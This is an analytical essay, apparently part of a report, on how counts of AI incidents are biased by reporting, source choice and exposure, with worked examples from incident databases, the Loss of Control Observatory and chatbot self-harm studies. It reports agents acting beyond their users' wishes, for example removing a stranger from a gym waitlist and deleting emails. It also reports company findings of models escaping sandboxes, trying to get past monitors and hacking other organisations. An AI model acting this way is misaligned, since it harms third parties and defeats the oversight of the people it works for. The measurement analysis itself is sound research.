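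IMD could make its clock easier to check without giving up expert judgement. It already argues that combining assessments works best when experts form them independently. Its experts could each choose a clock setting before discussing it, and IMD could publish the spread of their answers. IMD could also give the same evidence to a second panel that doesn't know the current setting. If the two panels were typically three minutes apart, a two-minute move would be too small to report as a change in risk.

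## Correcting for events that go unreported

An index can only include events its makers have heard of, and they never hear of most. *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (The News International, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a morning class. The user hadn't asked for this and didn't know about it at the time. The stranger presumably saw only that the class was full, so if the user had kept quiet, no monitor would have counted the event.

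An event has to pass six stages before it adds one to a monitor's count:

1. Detection: somebody notices that something went wrong.
2. Attribution: they realise that AI was involved.
3. Recording: they keep evidence, such as a log, a screenshot or a complaint.
4. Disclosure: the evidence becomes public.
5. Capture: the monitor's search finds it.
6. Scope: the coder decides that it fits the codebook.

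The recorded count is therefore:

recorded count = true events × detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × scope

Each of the six factors is the share of events that pass that stage, out of those that passed the stage before. Their product is the reporting probability, the chance that an event ends up in the dataset. In this invented example, 10,000 events happen in each of two years, and only the disclosure rate changes:

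| Stage | Share passing, year 1 | Events left, year 1 | Share passing, year 2 | Events left, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 5,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | 60% | 3,000 | 60% | 3,000 |
| Recording | 50% | 1,500 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Disclosure | 10% | 150 | 20% | 300 |
| Capture | 40% | 60 | 40% | 120 |
| Scope | 80% | 48 | 80% | 96 |

The count doubles even though AI did no more harm than before. It also doubles if each of the six shares rises by an eighth, a change that would be hard to notice at any single stage.

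New laws mostly affect the recording stage. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that no authority has to combine or publish these reports. California's law on frontier AI doesn't require public disclosure either. Companies seldom volunteer an account of an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of the incidents added to the AI Incident Database since it began tagging responses in 2023 had a public response from the developer or deployer.

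### What reaches the newspapers

Researchers can measure the reporting probability only where someone has kept a fuller record of events than the press provides. In *Images of Protest* (1996), the sociologists John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith used police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C. These records, based largely on permits, listed 1,209 demonstrations in 1982 and 1,856 in 1991. They looked for each demonstration in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the news programmes of the three national television networks.

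The number of demonstrations in police records grew by more than half between 1982 and 1991, but the share that received any news coverage fell from about 13% to about 7%. Someone who relied on the news would have counted roughly 160 demonstrations in 1982 and 130 in 1991, and concluded that protest was declining.

The best predictors of coverage were the size of the demonstration and whether its subject was already prominent in the news. A monitor can't assume that a subject's prominence stays constant. After a widely reported suicide involving a chatbot, editors are more likely to run a story about a similar death, and a family is more likely to look through the chats. The recorded cases would then cluster in time even if the deaths were evenly spread.

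In the 2015 article *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, the political scientist Nils Weidmann made a similar comparison for the war in Afghanistan, matching events from news reports with the American military's records. For events that appeared in both, the press was generally fairly accurate about where they happened and how many people died, although errors were larger where there were few potential witnesses. Weidmann advised caution with analyses at a scale finer than roughly 50 kilometres.

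A bigger problem was that the press missed more events in some places than in others. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found in 2013 that African areas with mobile-phone coverage had more political violence, and suggested that phones helped armed groups to organise. But phones also help witnesses to call journalists. Suppose two districts have 100 attacks each, and the press reports 60 in the district with coverage and 30 in the district without it. A researcher with only the news reports would conclude that phones double the violence.

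In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016), Weidmann used the Afghan military records to separate the two explanations, and found that the press was more likely to report an attack if it happened within reach of a phone network. Weidmann also proposed a check for places without military records, which is to repeat the analysis on increasingly deadly events. Attacks that kill many people are hard to miss even without phones, so if the effect shrinks, as it did in Africa, reporting probably caused part of it.

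Coding agents are somewhat like the districts with phones because their failures are easy to report. A user can copy an agent's logs into a post within seconds, while a patient who gets bad advice because a clinic's software misread a scan has no log to copy. Weidmann's check may work less well for AI because it relies on serious events being harder to hide. A company has more reason to keep quiet when its agent destroys customers' data than when the agent deletes a test folder.

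### AI coverage by country and politics

Editors also differ in which AI risks they consider newsworthy. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify 12,385 articles describing a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into the seven risk areas that MIT's tracker also uses. GPT-4o had a macro-F1 score of 0.90 on 300 effects that the researchers had coded themselves.

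The table shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned three of the risks. One article can mention several.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
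| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

If a monitor that had used only American newspapers added an equal number of articles from India, the share of articles about socioeconomic and environmental harm would fall from 37% to 33%, and the share about discrimination from 20% to 18%. A monitor that didn't publish its list of sources could easily present these modest shifts as trends.

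Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing ones. Discrimination appeared in 36.1% and 24.9%, respectively. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-wing outlets, compared with 40.2% of those from outlets just right of centre.

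The same category often contained very different complaints. Under discrimination, right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour. Under failures of AI safety, right-wing outlets wrote about human extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about guardrails that break easily. Anyone monitoring loss of control could therefore find more relevant articles just by adding right-wing outlets. However, Allaham and colleagues give only examples of this contrast and don't count how common it was.

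Harm from the way people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, received the least coverage, at 9.3% of articles. The study period ends before most of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, so a monitor that set its priorities by the news in 2024 would have given little weight to a harm that soon became one of the most prominent.

The study can't show how likely any given event is to be reported. Indian newspapers may write less about discrimination by AI because there is less of it in India, or because reporters there hear less about it. The sample also leans towards free websites, because paywalls and dead links blocked all but 31,252 of the 178,172 articles.

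### Estimating the events that two lists both miss

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch shows what share of the population the first catch contained. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for two lists of events:

estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) / events on both lists

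Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 50, and 20 are on both. List A then includes 20 of list B's 50 incidents, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all incidents, the total is 60 divided by 0.4, or 150. The two lists together contain 90 different incidents, so about 60 are on neither list.

Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan introduced this method to conflict research in 2015 with *No News Is Good News*. They compared Associated Press and Agence France-Presse reports in a database of protests, riots and other social conflict in Africa. They estimated that the two agencies together reported about 76% of all such events, and a much larger share of the more significant ones. A researcher studying deadly riots could therefore use the data with little concern about missing events, while one studying small strikes would need a correction.

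The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. Lists that copy from each other violate this assumption. Suppose there are again 150 incidents and list A has 60, but half of list B's 50 entries now come from list A. Of the 25 that list B found independently, about 10 would also be on list A, so the overlap is 35. The formula gives a total of 86, and the estimate of missed incidents falls from 60 to 11. MIT's tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so applying the formula to those two lists would give an estimate of zero missed incidents.

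Two databases have much the same problem if they draw on the same newspapers, even if neither copies from the other. Suppose each database has a 90% chance of including each of 50 famous incidents and a 5% chance of including each of 450 obscure ones. Each would include about 68 incidents, and about 42 would be in both. The formula would then give a total of about 110, but the true total is 500.

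Hendrix and Salehyan's two agencies probably also tended to notice the same events. If so, they caught less than 76% of them. Making a separate estimate for each type of event reduces the error, as long as the researcher can tell the types apart. But in the example, only about one obscure incident would be on both lists. The estimate for obscure incidents would be about 500 with an overlap of one and about 250 with an overlap of two, and the formula doesn't work with no overlap.

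The Loss of Control Observatory, which searches posts on X, and the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on the news, are more independent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had found. But the two sources differ so much in scope that the formula would overestimate the total. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Suppose that 100 of these happened in June and July, when the Observatory recorded 464, and that five appear in both. The formula gives a total of 9,280. However, many incidents in the database are deepfake scams and other harms that the Observatory doesn't look for. If only 20 of the 100 fit the Observatory's definition, the estimate falls to 1,856.

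### Bounds

When no single estimate of the reporting probability is credible, a monitor can still publish a range for the total number of events. If it believes the probability lies between 2% and 20%, a count of 100 reported events implies between 500 (100 / 0.20) and 5,000 (100 / 0.02) events in total. The range is wide, but it is less misleading than the count alone, which readers will take for the total.

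Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm already recorded in public databases as a hard lower bound for their estimates. An analyst gives a median and an uncertainty factor. With a median of 1,000 cases and a factor of 5, the true number has a 95% chance of lying between 200 and 5,000. If the databases already contain 300 cases, the analyst cuts off the part of the range below 300. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 and no better evidence exists, Mengesha and colleagues recommend publishing no estimate, and they count this as a finding.

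The lower bound depends on the accuracy of the records. If 60 of the 300 cases are false alarms or duplicates, the correct lower bound is 240.

Estimating a trend requires a bound on how much the reporting probability changed, rather than on its level. Suppose the count rises from 100 to 200 while the reporting probability is somewhere between 2% and 20% in both years. The true number of events could have risen from 500 to 10,000 or fallen from 5,000 to 1,000, so a monitor can't tell whether events became more common. But the monitor may have good reason to think that the probability rose or fell by a factor of no more than 1.5 between the two years, even if it doesn't know the level. The true number then grew by a factor of between 1.3 (2 / 1.5) and 3 (2 × 1.5). This is why Mengesha and colleagues consider trends more robust than totals, provided that the biases are stable.

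### How the Loss of Control Observatory counts

The Observatory is the best test of these ideas in AI because Shaffer Shane and colleagues publish how many posts remain after each stage of their search. The figures cover 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Stage | Posts or incidents left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X that match the search terms and include an image or a chat link | 3,391,950 | – |
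| Posts that a cheap language model considers possibly relevant | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scores at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

The cheap model is instructed to keep borderline posts, while Opus 4.6 is instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. This division of labour is sensible because Opus 4.6, the more expensive model, only has to read one post in 18.

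To test the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose 52 posts, some with examples of each behaviour they were looking for and some with none. Two experts scored every post, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70. The experts discussed any post on which they differed by more than two points, and for the rest the average of their scores served as the consensus. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each. Opus 4.6 came closest to the consensus, with an average kappa of 0.77. The other models ranged from fair to substantial agreement, and combining Opus 4.6 with a second model did not help.

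The 0.77 doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is a better coder than an expert, because the comparison favoured the model, as it did in MIT's pilot study. An average of two experts' scores contains less noise than either expert's scores. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also slightly inflates the top model's result.

A more serious problem is that 52 selected posts can't show how many of the 895 are false alarms. Opus 4.6 read more than 180,000 posts and accepted one in 205. If it wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 500, about 365 of the 895 would be false alarms. A test with a few dozen irrelevant posts would almost certainly miss an error rate that low. Experts could estimate the number of false alarms with little effort by reading a random 200 of the accepted posts.

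The test also covered only the scoring stage, so it gives no estimate of how many real incidents the cheap model rejected. Opus 4.6 never processed the 3.2 million posts that the cheap model rejected. If one in 10,000 of them described a real incident, the Observatory missed about 320.

Duplicate removal seems to have worked fairly well, though not perfectly. The final list counts five posts about the coding service Replit as five separate incidents. According to the paper, one is a round-up of several agents' mistakes and two are later reports of events already on the list.

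### Explanations for the rise

The Observatory recorded 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479. Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat the faster growth in incidents as possible, though not conclusive, evidence that misbehaviour itself increased.

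The comparisons rule out some explanations. If X had simply gained users, or if people had become more annoyed with AI in general, all three numbers should have grown at similar rates. Chance is also unlikely to explain the increase, because the average rose from 2 to 10 incidents per day, a highly significant difference.

They don't rule out growth in the use of agents. Most of the screened posts contain no credible evidence, and many probably have little to do with agents, so their number may not track the use of agents. The table divides the screened posts into two groups. The division is invented, but the totals are the Observatory's.

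| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened posts about agents (invented) | 1,000 | 4,900 | 4.9-fold |
| Other screened posts (invented) | 30,159 | 48,549 | 1.6-fold |
| All screened posts | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents per 100 posts about agents (invented) | 6.5 | 6.5 | None |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

In this scenario, people post more about agents because they use them more, and each post is just as likely to reveal an incident as before. Increased use then produces the whole gap between 4.9 and 1.7, without any change in how agents behave. This explanation is plausible because the OpenClaw framework and several more capable coding models came out during those five months.

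The comparisons also don't rule out that users became more willing to post good evidence. The attack on Shambaugh and the deletion of Summer Yue's emails both happened in the last month, and both spread widely on X. Users who had read about them knew what to look for and what a convincing screenshot looked like. Someone who had previously complained that an agent "went crazy" might now post the full log, which would raise the number of incidents without adding a post to the comparison group. The explanations can also combine. If the use of agents tripled and users became 63% more likely to post convincing evidence, the count would rise 4.9-fold.

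Later figures make a steady rise in misbehaviour harder to believe. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the Observatory's totals as 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. News reports called July a record, but the last period in the original study, the 32 days to 12 March, had 319 incidents:

| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
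| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

July may have been a record for a calendar month, but its daily rate was about the same as in late winter. June's rate is more surprising, at about half that. Agent use almost certainly didn't halve between March and June. Either agents behaved better for a while, or users lost interest in posting, or the Observatory changed its method after the prototype. The count can halve and double again within five months for reasons that a reader can't identify, so an alarm based on July's increase alone would have been premature.

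Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded this year. The count therefore depends heavily on the habits of one profession, whose members could move to another platform or lose interest in the subject. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory thinks its figures probably understate the problem, since a user has to notice an incident, see that it matters and report it publicly. The figures very likely do understate the number of incidents, but knowing this doesn't help establish whether incidents are becoming more or less common.

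A survey could directly measure users' willingness to post. Suppose the Observatory asked 2,000 users of agents every few months whether an agent had disobeyed them and whether they had posted evidence of it. If 400 had seen such behaviour and eight had posted about it, the estimated chance of posting would be 2%. With only eight posts, the true figure could be from about 1% to 4%, so the survey would miss small changes but would probably detect a threefold one. It would also show whether more users were seeing misbehaviour, including those whose employers don't let them post.

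### Incidents inside the AI companies

Nearly all the Observatory's evidence comes from outside the companies that build the models. In September 2026, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills, 2026). These included escaping from sandboxes (sealed test environments), hijacking websites and trying to get past monitors. The information came from unnamed sources, who expected the total to grow.

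The Axios total and the Observatory's 1,664 incidents count different things, so the ratio between them does not show that the public sees about one in twenty incidents. The Axios total combines real-world events with internal tests, which the Observatory excludes, and some of those tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. It also includes failed attempts, and most of its incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies.

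Mills notes that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At this scale, even a low flag rate produces many incidents. If a company runs 500,000 tests and flags 4% of them, it has 20,000 incidents. Running twice as many tests would give it 40,000 without any change in the model.

Incident rates depend heavily on what counts as an incident, as two figures from Anthropic show. Its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where the task couldn't be solved any other way. By contrast, PBS reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into other organisations. That is about one in 47,000 runs, roughly 700 times rarer than the escape attempts. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000, even if the review found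 every case. But the rate is based on a known number of runs, which neither the Observatory nor the Axios article has.

Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked another company. Without that disclosure, the three incidents might have stayed unnoticed in Anthropic's records, where no search of newspapers or social media could have found them.

The Axios report is therefore weak evidence about how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary use, but good evidence that companies hold many records outsiders have never seen. If OpenAI and Anthropic published 30,000 of these records next month, a monitor that added them to its count would show a sharp rise in risk. The entire increase would come from the disclosure stage, and the most open companies would look the most dangerous.

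## Separating more dangerous AI from more widely used AI

Even if a monitor recorded every incident, its count would rise whenever people used AI more. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a town grows, because more residents will catch flu even if the virus is no more infectious. They therefore divide the number of cases by the number of people who could have caught the disease. Mengesha and colleagues apply this to AI and call the denominator exposure, which they define as the opportunity for harm to occur:

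harm = exposure × harm per unit of exposure

Driverless cars are the easiest case because their use has an obvious measure, miles driven, and American regulators require companies to report crashes. Regulators recorded 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars' mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, which implies that crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage estimate depends on whether Waymo, the largest operator, drives 49% or 68% of the industry's miles, but the crash rate fell under either assumption, to 4.4 or 7.5.

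Dividing an incident count by miles driven doesn't help if the count itself is poor. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The monthly numbers from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12. When they used each source to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", the two sets of phases agreed little more than they would by chance (kappa 0.06).

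### A question with a denominator

Most AI harms have no equivalent of the mile. In McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a co-author of both studies asks whether AI is getting safer on a "miles traveled basis", and the first task is to decide what to count instead. Mengesha and colleagues do this with a monitoring question in four parts:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
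- **Opportunity:** what exposes the subject to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm to count.
- **Timeframe:** the period to count it over.

The main example concerns conversations between American users and chatbots (subject) in which the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm (opportunity). The question is how many of these conversations per calendar year (timeframe) include the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them (risk event). A question about teenagers, or about people rather than conversations, would be just as valid and might have a different answer.

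The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two consecutive periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. Direct measurement, such as official crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as surveys and traffic figures.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range is too wide to be useful.

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. Together, the two trends give a trajectory:

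| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: needs protection for those still exposed |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: needs continued monitoring | Receding: may need nothing more |

If the analyst can't establish the direction of both trends, the question is unclassifiable.

### Chatbots and self-harm

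No public source counts the conversations in the example. Incident databases supply only a minimum, which composite stories distort, so Mengesha and colleagues built their estimates from partial sources:

1. They started from ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of traffic to chatbots and the share of its users who are American. This gave about 34 million American chatbot users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
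2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. Multiplying month by month gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 and relevant conversations by a factor of 3, so harm per relevant conversation fell to 1.7 / 3, or about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper inverts the division, writing 3 / 1.7, but gives nearly the right answer, 0.55.) The trajectory is mitigating, although a monitor that counted only harmful conversations would have reported a rise of two thirds.

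To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues gave both harm estimates an uncertainty factor of 2 and both exposure estimates a factor of 1.5. A program repeatedly draws random values for all four estimates from these ranges, calculates the two trends and classifies each draw. It treats changes of less than about 5% as flat.

With these inputs, about 82% of draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and 4% are flat. The published weights are more cautious, at 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating, though mitigating is still six times as likely as escalating. The method moves weight from the trajectories to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about a trend's direction, so the 31.6% mostly reflects that disagreement, not the chance that nothing changed.

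### How much rests on OpenAI's figures

The 0.15% and the bad-response rates both come from OpenAI. Dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones cancels out the 0.15% and the number of users, except that user growth gives later months more weight. The result is the average bad-response rate, which was 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends entirely on applying one company's test scores to every chatbot. The simulation obscures this dependence because it draws harm and exposure independently, even though one was calculated from the other.

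OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that the company chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. The trend could still be right if ordinary conversations improved as much as difficult ones, and the October update provides some evidence that they did. Bad responses fell by 61% on the test, from 23% to 9%, and by an estimated 65% in real use.

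The assumed improvement in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, is much less certain. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reports that campaigners gave both models the same 120 prompts and got 63 harmful responses from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. Clinicians working with OpenAI found that the October version gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, which is a smaller reduction than the 87% implied by a fall from 60% to 8%.

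Suppose August brought no improvement and the October update cut the bad-response rate by 52%, from 60% to 29%. The 2025 average would then be about 49%, and harm per conversation would have fallen to only about 0.8 of its earlier level. With the same uncertainty factors, the simulation would give "unclassifiable" a weight of about 72%.

Extending the figures to other companies adds a further problem, because chatbots differ greatly. For Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, a language model played suicidal users in 960 conversations. The table shows how often a chatbot's conversation contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, with ranges across the versions tested and the stages of the crisis:

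| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 10–23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28–43% |
| Companion apps (Character.AI and Replika) | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65–100% |

An OpenAI model judged the conversations and may have favoured GPT-5.5, but that wouldn't explain why Claude did equally well. With gaps this large, a shift of users from ChatGPT to companion apps could raise harm per conversation even if every chatbot improved.

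Other evidence on the trend is mixed. Anthropic reports that the share of appropriate responses in its own tests of longer conversations rose from 56% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 86% with Opus 4.5. But *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5 responded harmfully to self-harm prompts in 12% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 44% and GPT-5.2 in 29%, though it compared them with a rival product, Ash, which performed best.

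In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how long 17 chatbots kept recommending outside help to a suicidal user who refused it. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the new one stopped sooner. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long a chatbot should persist, so whether stopping sooner counts as failing to discourage suicide depends on the codebook.

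### When attackers create the exposure

Cyberattacks were harder to classify. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many of the large financial organisations targeted in AI-assisted attacks had suffered data breaches. In the data they used, breaches at organisations known to be large fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most records didn't give the organisation's size, so it was unclear even whether harm had risen or fallen. Exposure was even harder to measure, because it would have to include failed attacks, which victims seldom report and may never notice. Because of these gaps in the data, they abstained from classifying cyberattacks.

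They also abstained on investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Nobody knows how many Americans were targeted by these scams. Dividing by the number of American adults online (about 249 million) would only reproduce the trend in complaints, because that number hardly changes.

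Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that scam attempts were growing faster than losses. This might mean that people were learning to recognise the scams, but it could also happen because AI lets scammers send more messages. Suppose a scammer sends 1,000 messages and robs 10 people, then uses AI to send 10,000 and robs 50. Harm per message has halved, but five times as many people have lost money, and AI caused the increase in exposure. For deliberate attacks, harm per attempt can therefore fall because attacks have become cheaper, even if defences haven't improved.

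### An incident index for insurers

Insurers want a figure for AI as a whole. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, compared the growth of two indices between 2023 and 2025, without trying to estimate an absolute rate:

| Index | What it averages | Level in 2025 (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of abuse and enforcement | 3.77 |
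| Usage | Users of ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT messages, text processed by models, and business spending on models (counted twice) | 19.26 |

Incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. They also fell in 44 of 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two data series. But leaving out series can't reveal a drop in the probability that an incident is reported if the drop affects most of the series. A drop in that probability from 10% to 2% would account for the entire decline.

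Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They have only three annual data points, and some series lack figures for 2023. They suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents. Their incident index mixes actual harm with lawsuit allegations and abuse that companies blocked, so better detection can raise it. On the usage side, newer models process far more text to answer the same question. They conclude that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents, but that the data can't support stronger claims.

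Only one comparison uses incidents and usage from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 12%. The combined indices imply a fall of about 56% a year. Better detection at OpenAI may have hidden part of a real improvement, but the large difference between the two estimates is a reason not to rely on the 80% figure.

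### Totals and catastrophes

Mengesha and colleagues caution that total harm can be large and rising even on a mitigating trajectory, where the rate of harm is falling, as in their chatbot example. They also caution that a concentrating trajectory may need more urgent attention than an escalating one if the harm is already great.

The objection is stronger for catastrophes, where a single event may be too many. If each use of AI has the same small, independent chance of causing one, then:

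chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − chance per use)^(number of uses)

Suppose each use of AI has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and there are 100 million uses a year. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 10%. If safeguards halve the chance per use while usage grows tenfold, the yearly chance rises to about 39%. The trajectory would count as mitigating even though the yearly chance had roughly quadrupled.

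A monitor that reported only the number of incidents per use would also miss changes in severity. Trout and colleagues find that incidents per use are falling while the worst losses appear to be growing, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

The rate is still useful for deciding what to do. Mengesha and colleagues suggest limiting deployment or access if harm is rising because exposure is growing, whereas a rising rate calls for work on the cause of the harm. They add that a full account should subtract the harm AI prevents, such as crashes that human drivers would have caused on the same journeys. A monitor should therefore publish the total, the exposure and the rate together.

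For some catastrophic risks, however, public usage is the wrong denominator, because a company can run a dangerous model internally before any customer has access to it. The three cases in which Anthropic's models hacked into other organisations happened during the company's own evaluations, which a count of users or conversations would not have included.

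## Testing whether scores give warning

Even a carefully corrected record of past incidents gives warning only if it helps people foresee something worse. To test this, researchers build a model on data up to a certain date, stop changing it, and compare its forecasts with what happened next. Testing a model on the events used to build it makes it look better than it is, and this was the main weakness of MIT's pilot study.

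The cut-off has to apply to the data as well. The AI Incident Database added the deletion of Summer Yue's emails almost four months after it happened, so a test that used the event's own date would include information that was not yet in the database. ViEWS, the Scandinavian project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict, allows for such delays. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 13 teams used data that ended in April 2024 to forecast the deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

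Four measures describe how well a warning system did on such unseen events:

- Precision is the share of its alarms that a crisis followed.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of crises for which it raised an alarm.
- Calibration is how closely its probabilities match what happens. Of all the cases to which it gave a 30% chance, about 30% should end in a crisis.
- Lead time is how long before the crisis the alarm came. An alarm three days ahead is no use to a government that needs three weeks to respond.

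A system can do well on one measure and still be useless. For example, a system that raises an alarm every day has perfect recall. One that gives every country the world's average risk is well calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish high-risk countries like Sudan from low-risk ones like Sweden.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose that 1% of cases end in crisis, and that a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Out of 10,000 cases:

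| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| No alarm | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms are right, or about 4%. The model catches most crises, but it also raises false alarms in a fifth of the quiet cases, and these far outnumber the crises. For half of its alarms to be right without any loss of sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.2%. Overall accuracy is misleading here because the model is right in 80% of cases, while someone who never raised an alarm would be right in 99%.

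The base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs, depends on how precisely the forecaster has to say where and when. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), 40% of countries had at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025. In the data of Hegre and colleagues, about 13% of countries have one in a given month, and about 1% of map squares some 55 kilometres across. The same model would do very differently on the three questions:

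| Where and when a conflict death occurs | Base rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| In a given country, within a year | 40% | 73% |
| In a given country, within a month | 13% | 37% |
| In a given map square, within a month | 1% | 4% |

An AI risk monitor could get excellent precision by warning that an AI system will harm somebody somewhere next month, but that warning would be too vague for anyone to act on.

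An alarm can be worth acting on even if only 4% of cases with an alarm end in crisis. In the example, a case with an alarm is about 15 times as likely to end in crisis as a case without one. If a response costs $1 million and reliably prevents $50 million of damage, it is worth making whenever the chance of a crisis is above 2%. If the response is to halt a whole industry, the threshold should be much higher. Because the threshold depends on these costs, the people who have to respond should choose it together with the forecasters.

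Some false alarms also point to a real danger. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that forecast violence in north-eastern Nigeria in early 2015, shortly before an army offensive pushed Boko Haram back. The forecasts for the quieter areas count as errors, although the long-term risk there remained. This is a fair point about Nigeria, but if every false alarm were excused this way, no warning could ever be counted as wrong.

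### Four variables and a balanced sample

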